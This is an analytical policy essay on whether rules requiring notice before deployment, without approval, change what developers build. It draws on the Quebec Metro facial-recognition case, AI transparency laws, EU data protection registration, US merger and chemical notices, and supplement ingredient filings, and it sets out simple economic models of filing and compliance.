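# Do rules that require notice before deployment, but not approval, change what developers build?

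## What notify-before-deploy rules are and how their effect can be measured

A notice rule legally requires an organisation to inform a public authority about a product before deploying it, but not to get the authority's permission. Chemical makers, merging companies and organisations that process personal data have worked under such rules for decades, and US states have begun to write related duties for the most capable AI models. The text of these statutes shows who must file, what and when, but not whether the duty changes what companies build, delay or drop.

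Metro, a Canadian grocery and pharmacy chain, made one such filing on 6 September 2024, telling Quebec's privacy regulator that it planned a database of faces. Cameras at the doors of some stores would compare everyone who came in with stored images of adults involved in earlier shoplifting or fraud incidents that had brought in the police, and a match would alert the store's managers. Quebec law requires a company to declare a biometric database (one that holds measurements of the body, such as faces or fingerprints) at least 60 days before switching it on, but the company does not have to wait for a reply. If the regulator had not responded, the notice rule would have let Metro start on 5 November.

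The rule required Metro only to give notice, but the regulator responded with an investigation and, for the time being, a ban. According to the decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025), the Commission opened the investigation on 2 October and asked Metro to hold off, and Metro agreed by email on 17 October. On 18 February 2025 the Commission prohibited the database because Metro did not plan to obtain people's express consent.

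### From publication to approval

Rules of this kind differ most in what an authority can do with the information. The weakest require only that a company publish a document, and no authority has a role before launch. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the largest general-purpose AI models), is one of these. In the text that CounselStack reproduces, the developer must publish a transparency report about a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, so the report can appear at the same time as the product. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, but developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

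New York's RAISE Act contains much the same duty. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The largest developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate such a model. The statement gives the company's identity, contacts and owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, so it is a notice about the developer more than about the model.

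The next type is pure notice, in which a company files with an authority that gains no special power to stop the product. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive (text hosted online by ASPE, a policy office in the US health department) came close to this. Organisations had to notify a national authority before almost any automatic processing of personal data, and the authority kept a register that anyone could inspect. The directive set no waiting period for most processing. Authorities could ban processing, but they had that power whether or not an organisation had given notice. Quebec has a similar duty alongside its 60-day rule. A company using biometrics to verify identity must tell the Commission before use, with no set interval, according to a chart by the law firm Gowling WLG.

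A waiting period gives the authority time to read the filing and respond. The best-known example is US merger law. The U.S. Code requires the parties to a large acquisition to file with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. Either agency can extend the wait by requesting more documents, but once the extended period ends, only a court can stop the deal.

Under a reserve power, the authority itself can restrict or prohibit the notified product. Metro's filing fell under such a rule. Another example is prior consultation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive. Article 36 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority when its own assessment finds that a planned use of personal data remains high-risk.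 If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, and it may use any of its ordinary powers, including a ban.

An approval rule, at the far end of the range, bars a company from deploying until the authority approves. The requirement to send the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice (PMN) before making or importing a new chemical is now such a rule, although the law's title still refers to "notices". Under the 2011 text of the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, a company filed 90 days ahead and could begin if the agency did nothing. The EPA could propose an order against the chemical, but if the company objected within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the agency had to seek an injunction or accept the objection. Congress changed this in 2016. The current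 U.S. Code forbids manufacture until the EPA has reviewed the notice and made a formal determination about the risk. If the EPA misses its deadline, it normally refunds the fee, but the company must still wait. The EPA's summary, *Legislative and Regulatory Authority for Reviewing New Chemicals under TSCA*, still describes the duty as 90 days' notice, under a warning that parts of the page may be out of date.

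| Regime, from publication to approval | Trigger | Waiting period | What silence means | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | None | Nothing; no authority has to respond | None attached to the report |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, above 10^26 training operations | None | Nothing; no authority has to respond | None attached to the report |
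| EU Data Protection Directive (1995) | Almost any automatic processing of personal data | None fixed | The organisation may proceed, unless the processing is of a type that needs a prior check | General power to ban processing |
| US merger notification | Size of the deal and, for mid-sized deals, of the companies | 30 days (15 for cash tender offers), longer if an agency asks for more information | The parties may close; the agencies can still sue later | Through a court |
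| US chemicals before 2016 | New chemical or significant new use | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company may start | EPA proposes an order; an objection sends the matter to court |
| GDPR prior consultation | The organisation's own finding of high risk | 8 weeks for the authority to advise, extendable by 6 | No stated effect; the rest of the GDPR still applies | The authority's own corrective powers |
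| Quebec biometric databases | Creation of a biometric database | 60 days | The company may switch it on; later orders remain possible | The Commission can suspend, prohibit or order destruction |
| US chemicals since 2016 | New chemical or significant new use | 90 days, extendable to 180, and until EPA decides | The company must keep waiting | EPA orders; no start without a determination |

Most regimes described as notification-only still give the regulator some power to intervene. Quebec's regulator can prohibit a database, the EPA could propose orders even though companies could proceed if they heard nothing, and European data protection authorities can use their corrective powers on any plan that reaches them. Of the rules in the table, only the two AI publication duties come with no such power. This limits what we can learn about AI rules from the older regimes. Even if companies redesigned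 their chemicals because the EPA might act, they might not have done so if the agency could only read their notices.

When a waiting period ends without a response from the agency, the notice rule no longer blocks the launch, but every other law still applies and the product can still be challenged. Under the explicit terms of the merger statute, for example, an agency's failure to act does not bar any later proceeding.

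### Five things that can happen to a product

A planned product can have one of five outcomes under a notice rule, each defined by comparison with what the company would have done without the rule.

- No change: the company launches the same product on the same day and does no extra work, perhaps because it never files.
- Paperwork only: the company writes and files the documents, and both the product and its date stay as they were.
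- Delay: the same product comes out later.
- Redesign: the company deploys something different. If it makes the change before filing, because it expects the authority to read the notice, this is anticipatory redesign; it may also make the change afterwards, in response to questions or an order.
- Abandonment: the company never deploys the product where the rule applies.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule matters most when measuring delay. If a company files notice while its engineers are still testing, a 60-day waiting period may not delay the launch at all, so the time between filing and launch is a poor measure of the delay the rule caused.

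Metro's case shows how hard it can be to classify a rule's effect, even with a published file. In a second decision, in April 2026, the Commission found that the pilot met the legal test of necessity, but its ban for lack of consent stayed in place pending an appeal, according to National Law Review's *The CAI's Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026). By July 2026 the project was about 20 months past its earliest start date, which counts as a delay, or as an abandonment if Metro loses and gives up. Metro may also have redesigned the pilot. The Commission credited it with limiting the pilot to ten named stores, keeping data for no more than eighteen months and storing no template of a face that produced no match. The finished design doesn't show why Metro chose those limits. They are anticipatory redesign if Metro chose them before September 2024 with the regulator in mind, probably an effect of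 the reserve power if it offered them under investigation, and no effect at all if it had always meant to run a small trial.

The record is clearer on consent. The Commission's declaration form asks how the company will obtain each person's express consent, and Metro left that question blank. Asked about alternatives for people who refuse, Metro answered that they could stay out of the stores. The duty to declare may have affected the project in other ways, but it did not lead Metro to fix the consent defect before filing, and the Commission then banned the project because of that defect.

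### Why counting filings does not help

Authorities can easily count the notices they receive, but that count doesn't measure how much a rule changes what companies build. Suppose two rules each cover 100 planned products. Under the first, companies drop ten products before filing, redesign twenty and leave seventy unchanged, then file notices for the remaining ninety. Under the second, companies change nothing and file notices for ninety products, illegally failing to file for the other ten. Both authorities receive ninety notices, although the first rule changed plans for thirty products and the second changed none.

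A notice can also arrive too late to affect anything. On 2 October 2020, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec received a declaration from the printing company Transcontinental for a facial recognition database with a start date of 23 September. The declaration still counts as one filing, like Metro's.

Delay can be measured if someone knows when the company had planned to launch. Redesign can be detected only if an earlier version survives, and a company that changes its plans before filing has no reason to send the authority the old one. Abandonment is harder still to detect, because a project dropped in its first month on lawyers' advice produces no notice, no decision and usually no announcement. Projects abandoned after filing are a little easier to detect, since a company can withdraw a premanufacture notice and officials can count withdrawals, but a withdrawal may not show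 whether the cause was the EPA's questions or a lost customer.

Secrecy also limits the public record. US law exempts merger filings from public disclosure unless they become relevant to a legal proceeding, and the EPA normally announces a new chemical by its generic class. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell what a company first proposed, let alone what it proposed after talking to the agency.

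A better method is to find a moment when the rule itself changed: a legislature introduced it, removed it, or moved the threshold that triggers it. A researcher can then follow products that the change affected and similar products that it did not, and compare the two:

effect = (change among affected products) − (change among unaffected products)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a new notice rule takes effect, the share of announced projects that companies cancel rises from 10 to 18 percent among covered products and from 10 to 13 percent among uncovered ones. The share among covered products would probably have risen by 3 points without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Congress made this sort of study possible when it changed the test for which mergers need a filing. Those amendments, in force from 1 February 2001, were the first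 significant ones since 1976, according to the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period* (2001).

The method has three requirements. The data must come from a source other than the notices, because raising the threshold reduces filings whether or not companies behave differently. Companies must not be able to get under the threshold by trimming the product, or the two groups are no longer comparable (though the trimming is itself a redesign and worth recording). There must also be a group the rule doesn't affect, which is probably the hardest condition to meet for frontier AI, since a handful of developers make the models and generally release the same model everywhere.

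### Telling the notice from the power behind it

Even a clean estimate of a rule's effect may not show whether the notice or the authority's reserve power caused it. A notice can cause a change by itself, because filling in the form may show a company a problem it had overlooked, or because the company may dislike what the public will read. A reserve power causes a change when the company acts because the authority could otherwise stop it. In practice, the two tend to occur together. Metro's promise of 17 October 2024 was formally voluntary, since no order yet existed. But without the declaration, the Commission might have learned of the cameras only once they were running, and Metro would have risked little by declining the Commission's request to wait if the Commission had lacked the power to prohibit them.

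The power can also affect projects long before anyone files a declaration. *Biométrie* (2022), a guide for organisations by the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec, lists the regulator's powers to suspend, prohibit and destroy, then advises readers to check that a project is lawful before they commit time and money to it. A company that takes this advice and drops its plan has responded to the reserve power, but the Commission's files will contain neither a declaration nor an order. Counting bans therefore understates the power's effect, for much the same reason that counting filings reveals little about the effect of the notice requirement.

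Separating the effect of notice from the effect of the agency's power to act requires a case in which one changed and the other did not. The merger amendments come close. They removed the notice and waiting period for some deals, but the agencies could still sue over those deals if they were anticompetitive. The 2016 chemicals reform did roughly the reverse. Companies still had to notify the EPA at least 90 days ahead, but Congress changed what the agency had to do with the notice and what happened if it did not respond.

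## How a duty to notify could change a developer's choices

A company that has to give notice may find a problem while writing it, lose money while it waits, redesign the product to avoid an objection, or worry about how customers, courts and journalists will interpret the filing. Officials who have read many notices may also write different rules for later products. These five effects would each leave somewhat different evidence, so researchers have some chance of telling them apart.

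### Writing the notice

On a notice form, a company typically has to describe what could go wrong with its product and what the company has done about those risks. To answer, it may have to question its engineers or run a test that nobody had planned. If it finds a defect that would cost more to leave in than to fix, the company will fix it, whether or not an official ever reads the form.

Companies may not look for such defects on their own, even when fixing them would save money. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explained why in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of rules that require companies to plan for a public goal, such as safe food, but let them choose the means. In their model, a company first decides whether to study a problem and then whether to act on what it finds. If a study has a 10 percent chance of finding a change that saves $1 million, it is worth $100,000 to the company,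 which will not spend more than that on it. If the law requires the study and the company finds the saving, it will make the change without further pressure.

A Massachusetts law of this kind requires companies to plan how to use less of certain toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show how many facilities would have made the same changes without the law.

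This works only where the company's interests overlap with the public's. Coglianese and Lazer thought that companies usually lack sufficient reason either to study the problem or to act on the results, and that such a company may treat planning as a "paper exercise". The threat of intervention can also give a company a reason to avoid the study. In a variation on their example, there is also a 10 percent chance that the study finds a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator then makes the company adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of the study falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000.

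Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, reached a similar result for new technologies. In their model, a company divides its resources between making a product work and investigating the harm it might do, and the regulator can act only after launch. If the regulator fines products with known harms but allows products whose harms are unknown, investigating can only expose the company to a fine. The company has more reason to investigate if the regulator can ban a product without proof of harm, since evidence might then keep the product on the market. The model covers products that companies can't easily modify, so it probably understates the value of investigating early. Still, it suggests that a company should face some consequence for writing "unknown" on a notice.

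If preparing a notice led developers to examine and change their own products, company records would show tests and design changes made after work on the notice began but before it was filed. Most of the changes would concern subjects on the form, and developers would make them even where the authority could not object. Metro left the answer on consent blank in its declaration, which is slight evidence against this effect.

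### Waiting

A waiting period costs a company money if the product is otherwise ready to sell, because revenue comes later and a competitor may get to the market first. But the cost usually falls on safe and risky designs alike, so it gives the company no reason to prefer the safe one. The wait is more likely to affect whether the company launches at all and when it files.

A company might redesign a product purely to shorten or avoid the wait before deployment, if the authority clears safer designs faster or if a safer design needs no notice. It might also make changes unrelated to safety, such as splitting a product in two to stay under a size threshold.

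If having to wait after giving notice affected developers' choices, we would expect companies to file earlier in development and products to cluster just below the threshold that requires notice. Companies would drop products with thin profit margins first. Those that sell in several places would launch first where they did not have to wait.

### The possibility of an objection

When an authority can object to a product after being notified of it, the main reason to expect developers to change their designs in advance is that they want to avoid an objection. A record of no objections could mean that this deterrent works perfectly or that the authority never reads the notices. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether developers change their designs after the authority announces an objection to someone else's product, or whether designs get riskier when the authority loses staff.

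A power to act after launch could lead companies to test more beforehand, as well as to change their designs. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares making companies pay for harm, letting a regulator order products off the market, and requiring approval before launch. With none of these in place, a company in the paper's model launches immediately and never withdraws its product. The paper also compares a withdrawal power with a liability rule that would lead the company to withdraw at the same point. If testing is cheap enough, the company launches later under the withdrawal power, because stronger evidence at launch delays any forced withdrawal.

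Whether the authority should intervene before or after launch depends partly on when it can learn something useful. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses a setting in which new information about harm arrives only once the activity is under way, when undoing it is costly. An authority that receives notice before deployment can object before customers start using the product, but it has to rely on a forecast.

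Giving the authority a full veto can lead companies to abandon products that would have turned out well, according to *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019). The paper models a company that pays for tests to persuade an evaluator to accept its product. The company keeps testing until the results are good enough to ask for acceptance or so discouraging that it gives up. An evaluator who can demand more evidence without paying for it demands a lot, so the company gives up sooner.

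If testing and delay cost nothing, society does best when the evaluator commits to a standard in advance, and leaving control with the company lets through too many harmful products. Once testing or delay becomes expensive enough, company control works better than a standard set in advance. A notice rule is closer to company control, because the developer decides when it has tested enough. The match is loose, however, because even in the company-control version somebody else can reject the product, as doctors and patients could in the early American drug market.

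### Publicity

If the authority publishes notices, a company may change a product because of how others might react to them. A hospital might refuse to buy it, a journalist might write about it, or an injured customer's lawyer might use the notice to show that the company knew of the danger. If companies respond to these pressures, redesign would be more common where notices are public than where they are confidential, and would mostly affect features that outsiders can understand. Buyers would also respond to what the notices contain, and plaintiffs would cite them in lawsuits. US merger filings are confidential, so publicity from the filings can't explain much of their effect.

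Public notice may give developers more reason to take care by making lawsuits more likely, but this effect is weakest for harms large enough to bankrupt them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives two reasons why companies that fear only lawsuits take too little care: victims may not sue, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets risks causing $1 billion of harm, and victims would sue half the time. If the harm happens, the company can expect to pay $50 million, or 5 percent of the damage. If a public notice made the harm easier to trace and raised the chance of a lawsuit to 80 percent, the company would expect to pay $80 million, which is still only 8 percent.

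### What authorities learn from notices

Officials who read many notices can see which hazards recur and which safeguards companies already use. They may then issue guidance, move a threshold or write a binding rule, which will change later products, including those from companies that have never filed a notice.

The regulator's main weakness in Shavell's model is that it can't see how dangerous each company's activity is, so it sets one standard, suited to the average risk. Companies with safe activities have to take too much care, and companies with dangerous ones take too little. Shavell found that combining a standard with liability is generally better than using either alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies beyond the minimum. If companies have few assets or rarely face lawsuits, though, only the standard makes them take care. Notices could help the regulator set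 different standards for different risks. They could also reveal a hazard common to the whole industry that no single company has recognized. Shavell considered a regulator with this kind of knowledge in an extension of the model, but he did not say how the regulator would get it.

If notices changed products by helping officials write later rules, those rules would draw on the contents of earlier notices, and products would change years after the notice rule took effect. A comparison of products covered and not covered by the notice rule could easily miss this effect, because the later rules may apply to both.

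### A small model

Some of these routes work against each other, which a small model can help illustrate. A developer can build a riskier design or a safer one, and must give notice for either. The numbers are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Extra profit from the riskier design | 2 |
| c | Cost of filing | 0.1 |
| w | Cost of delay | 0.5 |
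| p | Chance that the authority reviews the notice | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that it objects to the riskier design, if it reviews | 0.4 |
| L | Cost to the developer of an objection | 15 |
| m | Chance of getting caught for not filing | varies |
| F | Cost of getting caught | varies |

The authority never objects to the safer design. The developer has three options worth considering, and we can compare each with launching the safer design when there is no notice rule.

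| Option | Payoff | With reserve power | Pure notice (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the riskier design | D − c − w − pqL | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| File the safer design | −c − w | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Launch the riskier design without filing | D − mF | 2 − mF | 2 − mF |

A developer that files will choose the safer design if pqL is greater than D, its gain from the riskier design. In this example, pqL is 0.5 × 0.4 × $15 million = $3 million and D is $2 million, so the developer redesigns. But it could also choose not to file. It prefers filing the safer design to launching the riskier one in secret only if mF is greater than D + c + w, which is $2.6 million. If the authority catches one in ten developers that fail to file, F has to exceed $26 million, or thirteen times D.

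The reserve power therefore depends on detection. Suppose mF is 1.5. Under pure notice, the developer files the riskier design, because that earns 1.4 and hiding it earns 0.5. Under the reserve power, filing either design loses money, so the developer hides the riskier one. The product is the same, but the authority no longer receives notice of it. Doubling the loss from an objection, L, to 30 doesn't change the developer's choice.

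Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied the more general problem of getting people to report their own harmful acts. They found that self-reporting saves enforcement effort, because the authorities don't need to catch the people who come forward, and that those people bear less risk, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. People will report only if it costs them no more than the expected penalty for silence. Being honest costs the developer here c + w plus the smaller of D and pqL, which comes to 2.6 under the reserve power and 0.6 under pure notice.

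The authority must also review enough notices. With these numbers, the developer files the riskier design if fewer than one notice in three is reviewed. Review is expensive because officials check products that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argued that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs.

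Under pure notice, q is zero and so is pqL. The riskier design beats the safer one by the full 2 million however much filing and waiting cost, because both designs bear those costs equally. A redesign must then come from self-examination or publicity. If the developer discovers while writing the notice that the riskier design has a defect that would cost 2.5 million in refunds, D falls from 2 to −0.5 and it switches. It also switches if it expects to lose 2.5 million in sales once customers read the notice, but in that case it could avoid the loss by not filing, so mF again has to exceed 2.6. Publicity thus creates the same temptation to hide as a reserve power does. (If the safer design needed no notice at all, the developer could also redesign to save c + w, but only if that came to more than 2.)

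In the model, the developer can also abandon the product. Suppose the safer design would earn only 0.4 million before the costs of the notice rule. Filing and waiting cost 0.6 million, so the developer would lose money by filing the safer design. If mF is 3, hiding the riskier design also loses money, so the developer drops the product.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is probably honest uncertainty about risk. It assumes the developer knows which design is riskier and how likely an objection is. A real developer might put q at 0.2, which makes pqL 1.5, and file the riskier design in good faith. The authority can also make mistakes. If it objected to the safer design 20 percent of the time and the riskier one 40 percent of the time, only the 20-point difference would affect the developer's choice, and redesign would save an expected 1.5 million at a cost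 of 2 million. An authority that objected to both designs equally often would not influence the choice between them, no matter how strict it was.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assumed that AI developers disagree widely about how dangerous their products are and that the regulator can't observe these beliefs. They showed that a tax on expected harm then fails to produce the best outcome. Their alternative is for the regulator to choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and then use the trial's results to decide between release and withdrawal. This amounts to an approval rule. Under a notice rule, the developer would decide whether to release immediately or run a trial first.

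Companies also deal with the same authority many times. A company that files every year may be candid about one product so that the authority reviews the next one faster. It may also learn that the authority usually settles for a small change, which weakens its reason to redesign before filing. If an objection costs only 4 million because the company can negotiate, pqL is 0.8 million, and the company will file the riskier design and make any changes after giving notice.

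A public objection to one product may damage a company's reputation and hurt sales of its other products. This raises L, which makes redesign more attractive to a company that files. A company caught hiding a product may lose customers' trust as well as paying a fine. This raises F, and of the two effects, only this one makes a company more likely to file.

### The case that disclosure produces paperwork

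Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, are the best-known critics of laws that require disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they surveyed evidence from areas including consumer protection, lending and medical consent, and concluded that disclosures neither inform people nor improve their decisions. Ben-Shahar (2014) went further in the book that followed, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, Schwarcz (2024) summarises their argument that most people have little reason to read disclosures, can't understand them if they try, and can't turn what they learn into better decisions.

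Several reviewers thought that Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) went too far in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*. Schwarcz accepts that disclosure has repeatedly failed individuals facing unfamiliar choices but thinks they are too pessimistic about fixing it. An essay in The Regulatory Review objects that they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. A more hostile reply there agrees that disclosure fails but blames governments for using it as a "fig leaf" when they should be regulating. Despite the reply's hostility, Ben-Shahar and Schneider also want policymakers to work out which problems need a real regulatory response.

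Most of this criticism concerns documents for ordinary people, whereas a notice goes to an office that employs people to read it. That difference helps only if the office has enough readers and they understand the subject. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the food safety plans they were supposed to check. Officials without such expertise could receive every notice on time and still have almost no effect on what companies build.

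The criticism also has less force when the disclosure is meant for readers inside the company. Coglianese and Lazer treat a disclosure rule as a simple form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers aware of the harm their company does. Such a rule could succeed even if the public never read the disclosure. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that these strategies can produce good results, though probably not large or reliable enough for them to be the main form of environmental protection.

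## Whether developers file the notices they owe

A notice rule can do little about a product whose maker never files. In the model of the previous section, a developer files only if it expects to lose more by not filing. Low filing rates under two broad notice duties suggest that many companies expect to lose less. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required most organisations to register their use of personal data, and a US law of 1994 requires supplement makers to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of new ingredients. There is one rough estimate for each duty of the share of required notices that were filed. Both are below a third, although the European estimate covers only one profession in Northern Ireland.

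### What the European duty covered

Article 18 of the directive required organisations to file a notice. Under Article 19, the notice had to give at least the organisation's name and address, its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, any planned transfers outside the EU, and a general description of security measures. The public register showed everything except the security description. Unless national law exempted them, a dentist with a computerised patient list and a supermarket chain profiling millions of shoppers both had to file a notice.

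Countries could exempt processing that was unlikely to harm anyone's rights, and organisations that appointed an independent data protection official. They used these options unevenly. Denmark exempted lawyers and accountants who handled data only about their clients, and Italy widened its exemptions in 2004. Leith (2006) noted in *Squeezing Information out of the Information Commissioner* that Britain, by contrast, expected almost every commercial user of data to register. The Article 29 Working Party, the national authorities' joint advisory body, compared the countries' systems in a 2005 report. Some laws required notice of all processing except listed exemptions, while others required it only for listed uses. The Working Party's *Advice paper on notification* (2011) judged that the earlier report's conclusions still held.

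Article 20 also required each country to identify the kinds of processing likely to present specific risks. The authority or the organisation's data protection official had to examine such processing before it started, a step called "prior checking". In many countries the authority learned of these cases through the ordinary notice. Of the 25 authorities that the Working Party surveyed for its 2011 paper, 15 linked notification to prior checking.

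### How many organisations registered

Nobody measured compliance across the EU. The European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC)* (2003) describes underfunded authorities that gave enforcement a low priority and "very patchy compliance" by organisations that saw little risk of getting caught. The Commission based this judgement, which covered data protection law as a whole, on anecdotes and a few hard figures.

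One of those figures was for a related kind of filing, the reports that national authorities had to send the Commission when they authorised certain transfers of data outside the EU. The Commission called the number of reports "derisory" and thought that, together with other evidence, it suggested many organisations were sending data abroad without authorisation. Some authorities may also have failed to report authorisations they had granted, since the Commission asked them to set up proper arrangements for reporting to it.

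Leith measured compliance in Northern Ireland more directly. In December 2005 he searched the British register for the solicitors listed in the local Yellow Pages and found perhaps 30 percent of them. The method was crude, because a firm registered under another name would appear to be missing. But solicitors ought to be better than most at finding out what the law requires, and Leith thought many did not see themselves as "data controllers", the law's term for organisations that decide how to use personal data.

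Registration cost only £35 a year, so the fee is unlikely to have put many solicitors off. The risk of punishment was also small. In its 2005 annual report, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which kept the register, noted eight prosecutions for failure to notify, most of them against solicitors. If only 10,000 British organisations were failing to register, eight prosecutions a year would give each less than one chance in a thousand of being taken to court. If registering cost nothing beyond the fee, an organisation concerned purely with money would register only if a prosecution would cost it more than £43,750.

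Even so, the register had 259,296 entries in March 2005. Many organisations evidently registered without making this calculation, perhaps because they wanted to obey the law or avoid the embarrassment of a prosecution. The model, in which developers care only about money, therefore probably predicts too little filing, at least where a notice is cheap to file and reveals little.

Countries other than Britain were also lenient. According to the news report *Data violations unpunished in EU* (2010), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that prosecutions and sanctions for data protection violations were limited or non-existent in several countries, including France, Germany and Poland. In some countries, operators of surveillance cameras did not register them, so the authorities did not supervise those cameras.

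### What the authorities did with the notices

The 25 authorities in the Working Party's survey disagreed about whether the notices were useful. Six considered all the information useful and four considered none of it useful. The others generally wanted to know an organisation's purposes and the types of data it held, but some had little use for the descriptions of security measures. The authorities most often used notices for inspections and audits, to contact organisations and to inform the public. Many had to ask for more details before they could decide anything, because the forms used broad, rather vague categories.

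A register could also be worth keeping for its fees, which give an authority a reason to pursue people who don't file but little reason to read the notices. Eight countries charged for notification, and the fees provided between 1.2 and 100 percent of the budgets of the authorities that received them. British fees brought in about £9 million a year. The UK government department responsible for the law had reported a growing view that notification "serves no, or very little, data protection purpose", yet Britain had no plans to widen its exemptions. Leith suspected that the department had softened its criticism because the income might be lost.

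Companies that operated in several countries had a different complaint. *Review of the European Data Protection Directive* (Robinson, Graux and colleagues, 2009) assessed the law for the UK regulator, drawing on 50 interviews and a workshop. According to a law firm's summary, Proskauer's *New Report Finds Much Room for Improvement in EU Data Protection Law* (2009), the review criticised notification because every country had its own procedure, which made filing in several expensive. The Commission had made much the same criticism in 2003 and recommended more use of the exemptions.

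### Abolition, and the case for registers

The EU's legislators ended the general duty when they replaced the directive. They wrote in Recital 89 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) that the duty had created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". They wanted to replace it with procedures aimed at high-risk processing, which now include prior consultation. A recital explains the reasons for a law, so it is weaker evidence than a study of what organisations did. This one also leaves open whether registration helped in some cases.

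Leith, who had found so many solicitors missing, still wanted to keep and improve the register. He thought researchers could use it to map who held which data and so learn how privacy law worked in practice. He read the entry for the Countryside Alliance, a group that campaigned for hunting, as saying that the group recorded its opponents' political opinions, health and sex lives. The entry for dunnhumby, a company that analysed shoppers' data, was sparse, although the company's marketing promised details of every consumer in the UK. Leith concluded that organisations often worded their entries to reveal as little as possible. If so, the authority learned less than a high filing rate would suggest.

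Leith had trouble getting the Information Commissioner's Office to treat the register as a source of evidence. The public could search it only by registration number, name, postcode or subdivision of an organisation. When he asked how many entries for each purpose included sensitive data, the office replied that its search tools could not produce the count.

The Working Party also defended notification on the grounds that filling in the form made organisations find out what personal data they held, which resembles the self-examination effect described earlier. For many companies, this was the start of taking data protection seriously. The authorities valued knowing whom they regulated and how to reach them. But they added that organisations often forgot about the form until they had to renew it or something significant changed. They gave no example of an organisation that had altered a planned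 system because it had to notify.

### New ingredients in American supplements

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, US companies can sell vitamins, herbal extracts and other supplements without approval. If a supplement contains a new dietary ingredient, broadly one that was not on the US market before 15 October 1994, the company must send the FDA its evidence of safety at least 75 days before selling it. Companies don't have to file for an ingredient that is already in the food supply in the same chemical form. A company that files and hears nothing may go ahead. This is close to a pure notice requirement, because the FDA can act against an unsafe supplement whether or not anyone has filed.

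In 2016 the FDA estimated that more than 55,600 supplements were on the market and that companies launched 5,560 new ones a year. It had received fewer than 1,000 notices since 1994. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Supplement Industry Begins Analyzing Long-Awaited Revised NDI Draft Guidance*, the agency evaluated about 750 of them between 1995 and the end of 2014, or fewer than 40 a year. Companies therefore appear to file notices for less than 1 percent of the supplements they launch.

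The comparison is misleading because most new supplements are probably made from old ingredients. A better denominator is the number of notices companies should have filed. *FDA releases guidance in effort to boost NDI submissions* (Long, 2022) reported that an FDA official put this number at 4,600 in 2019, and that the agency had received about 1,200 notices by May 2022. That implies a filing rate of about 26 percent. The true rate would be somewhat lower if more notices became due between 2019 and 2022, or if some of the 1,200 were repeat filings for the same ingredient.

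The estimate of 4,600 also supports part of the industry's case. It averages 184 notices a year over the 25 years to 2019, or about 3 percent of the FDA's figure for annual launches. So by the agency's own estimates, most new supplements needed no notice.

### Why supplement makers do not file

A company decides for itself whether it owes a notice. It may conclude that none is due because its ingredient was on sale before the 1994 cut-off, or because people already eat it in food. The food exemption can rest on the company's own determination, made without telling the FDA, that a substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) in food. The company can then use the substance in a food and later in a supplement without filing anything at either stage.

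If the company is wrong, its supplement legally counts as adulterated, as the law blog Daily Intake's *New Draft Guidance on FDA Enforcement Discretion for Past Due NDI Notifications* (2022) explained. In the model, F may be high because this penalty is serious on paper, but m is low because the FDA has to find the product and bring the case. Officials would have to pick out an unfamiliar ingredient among tens of thousands of supplements and then establish whether anyone had sold it before 1994.

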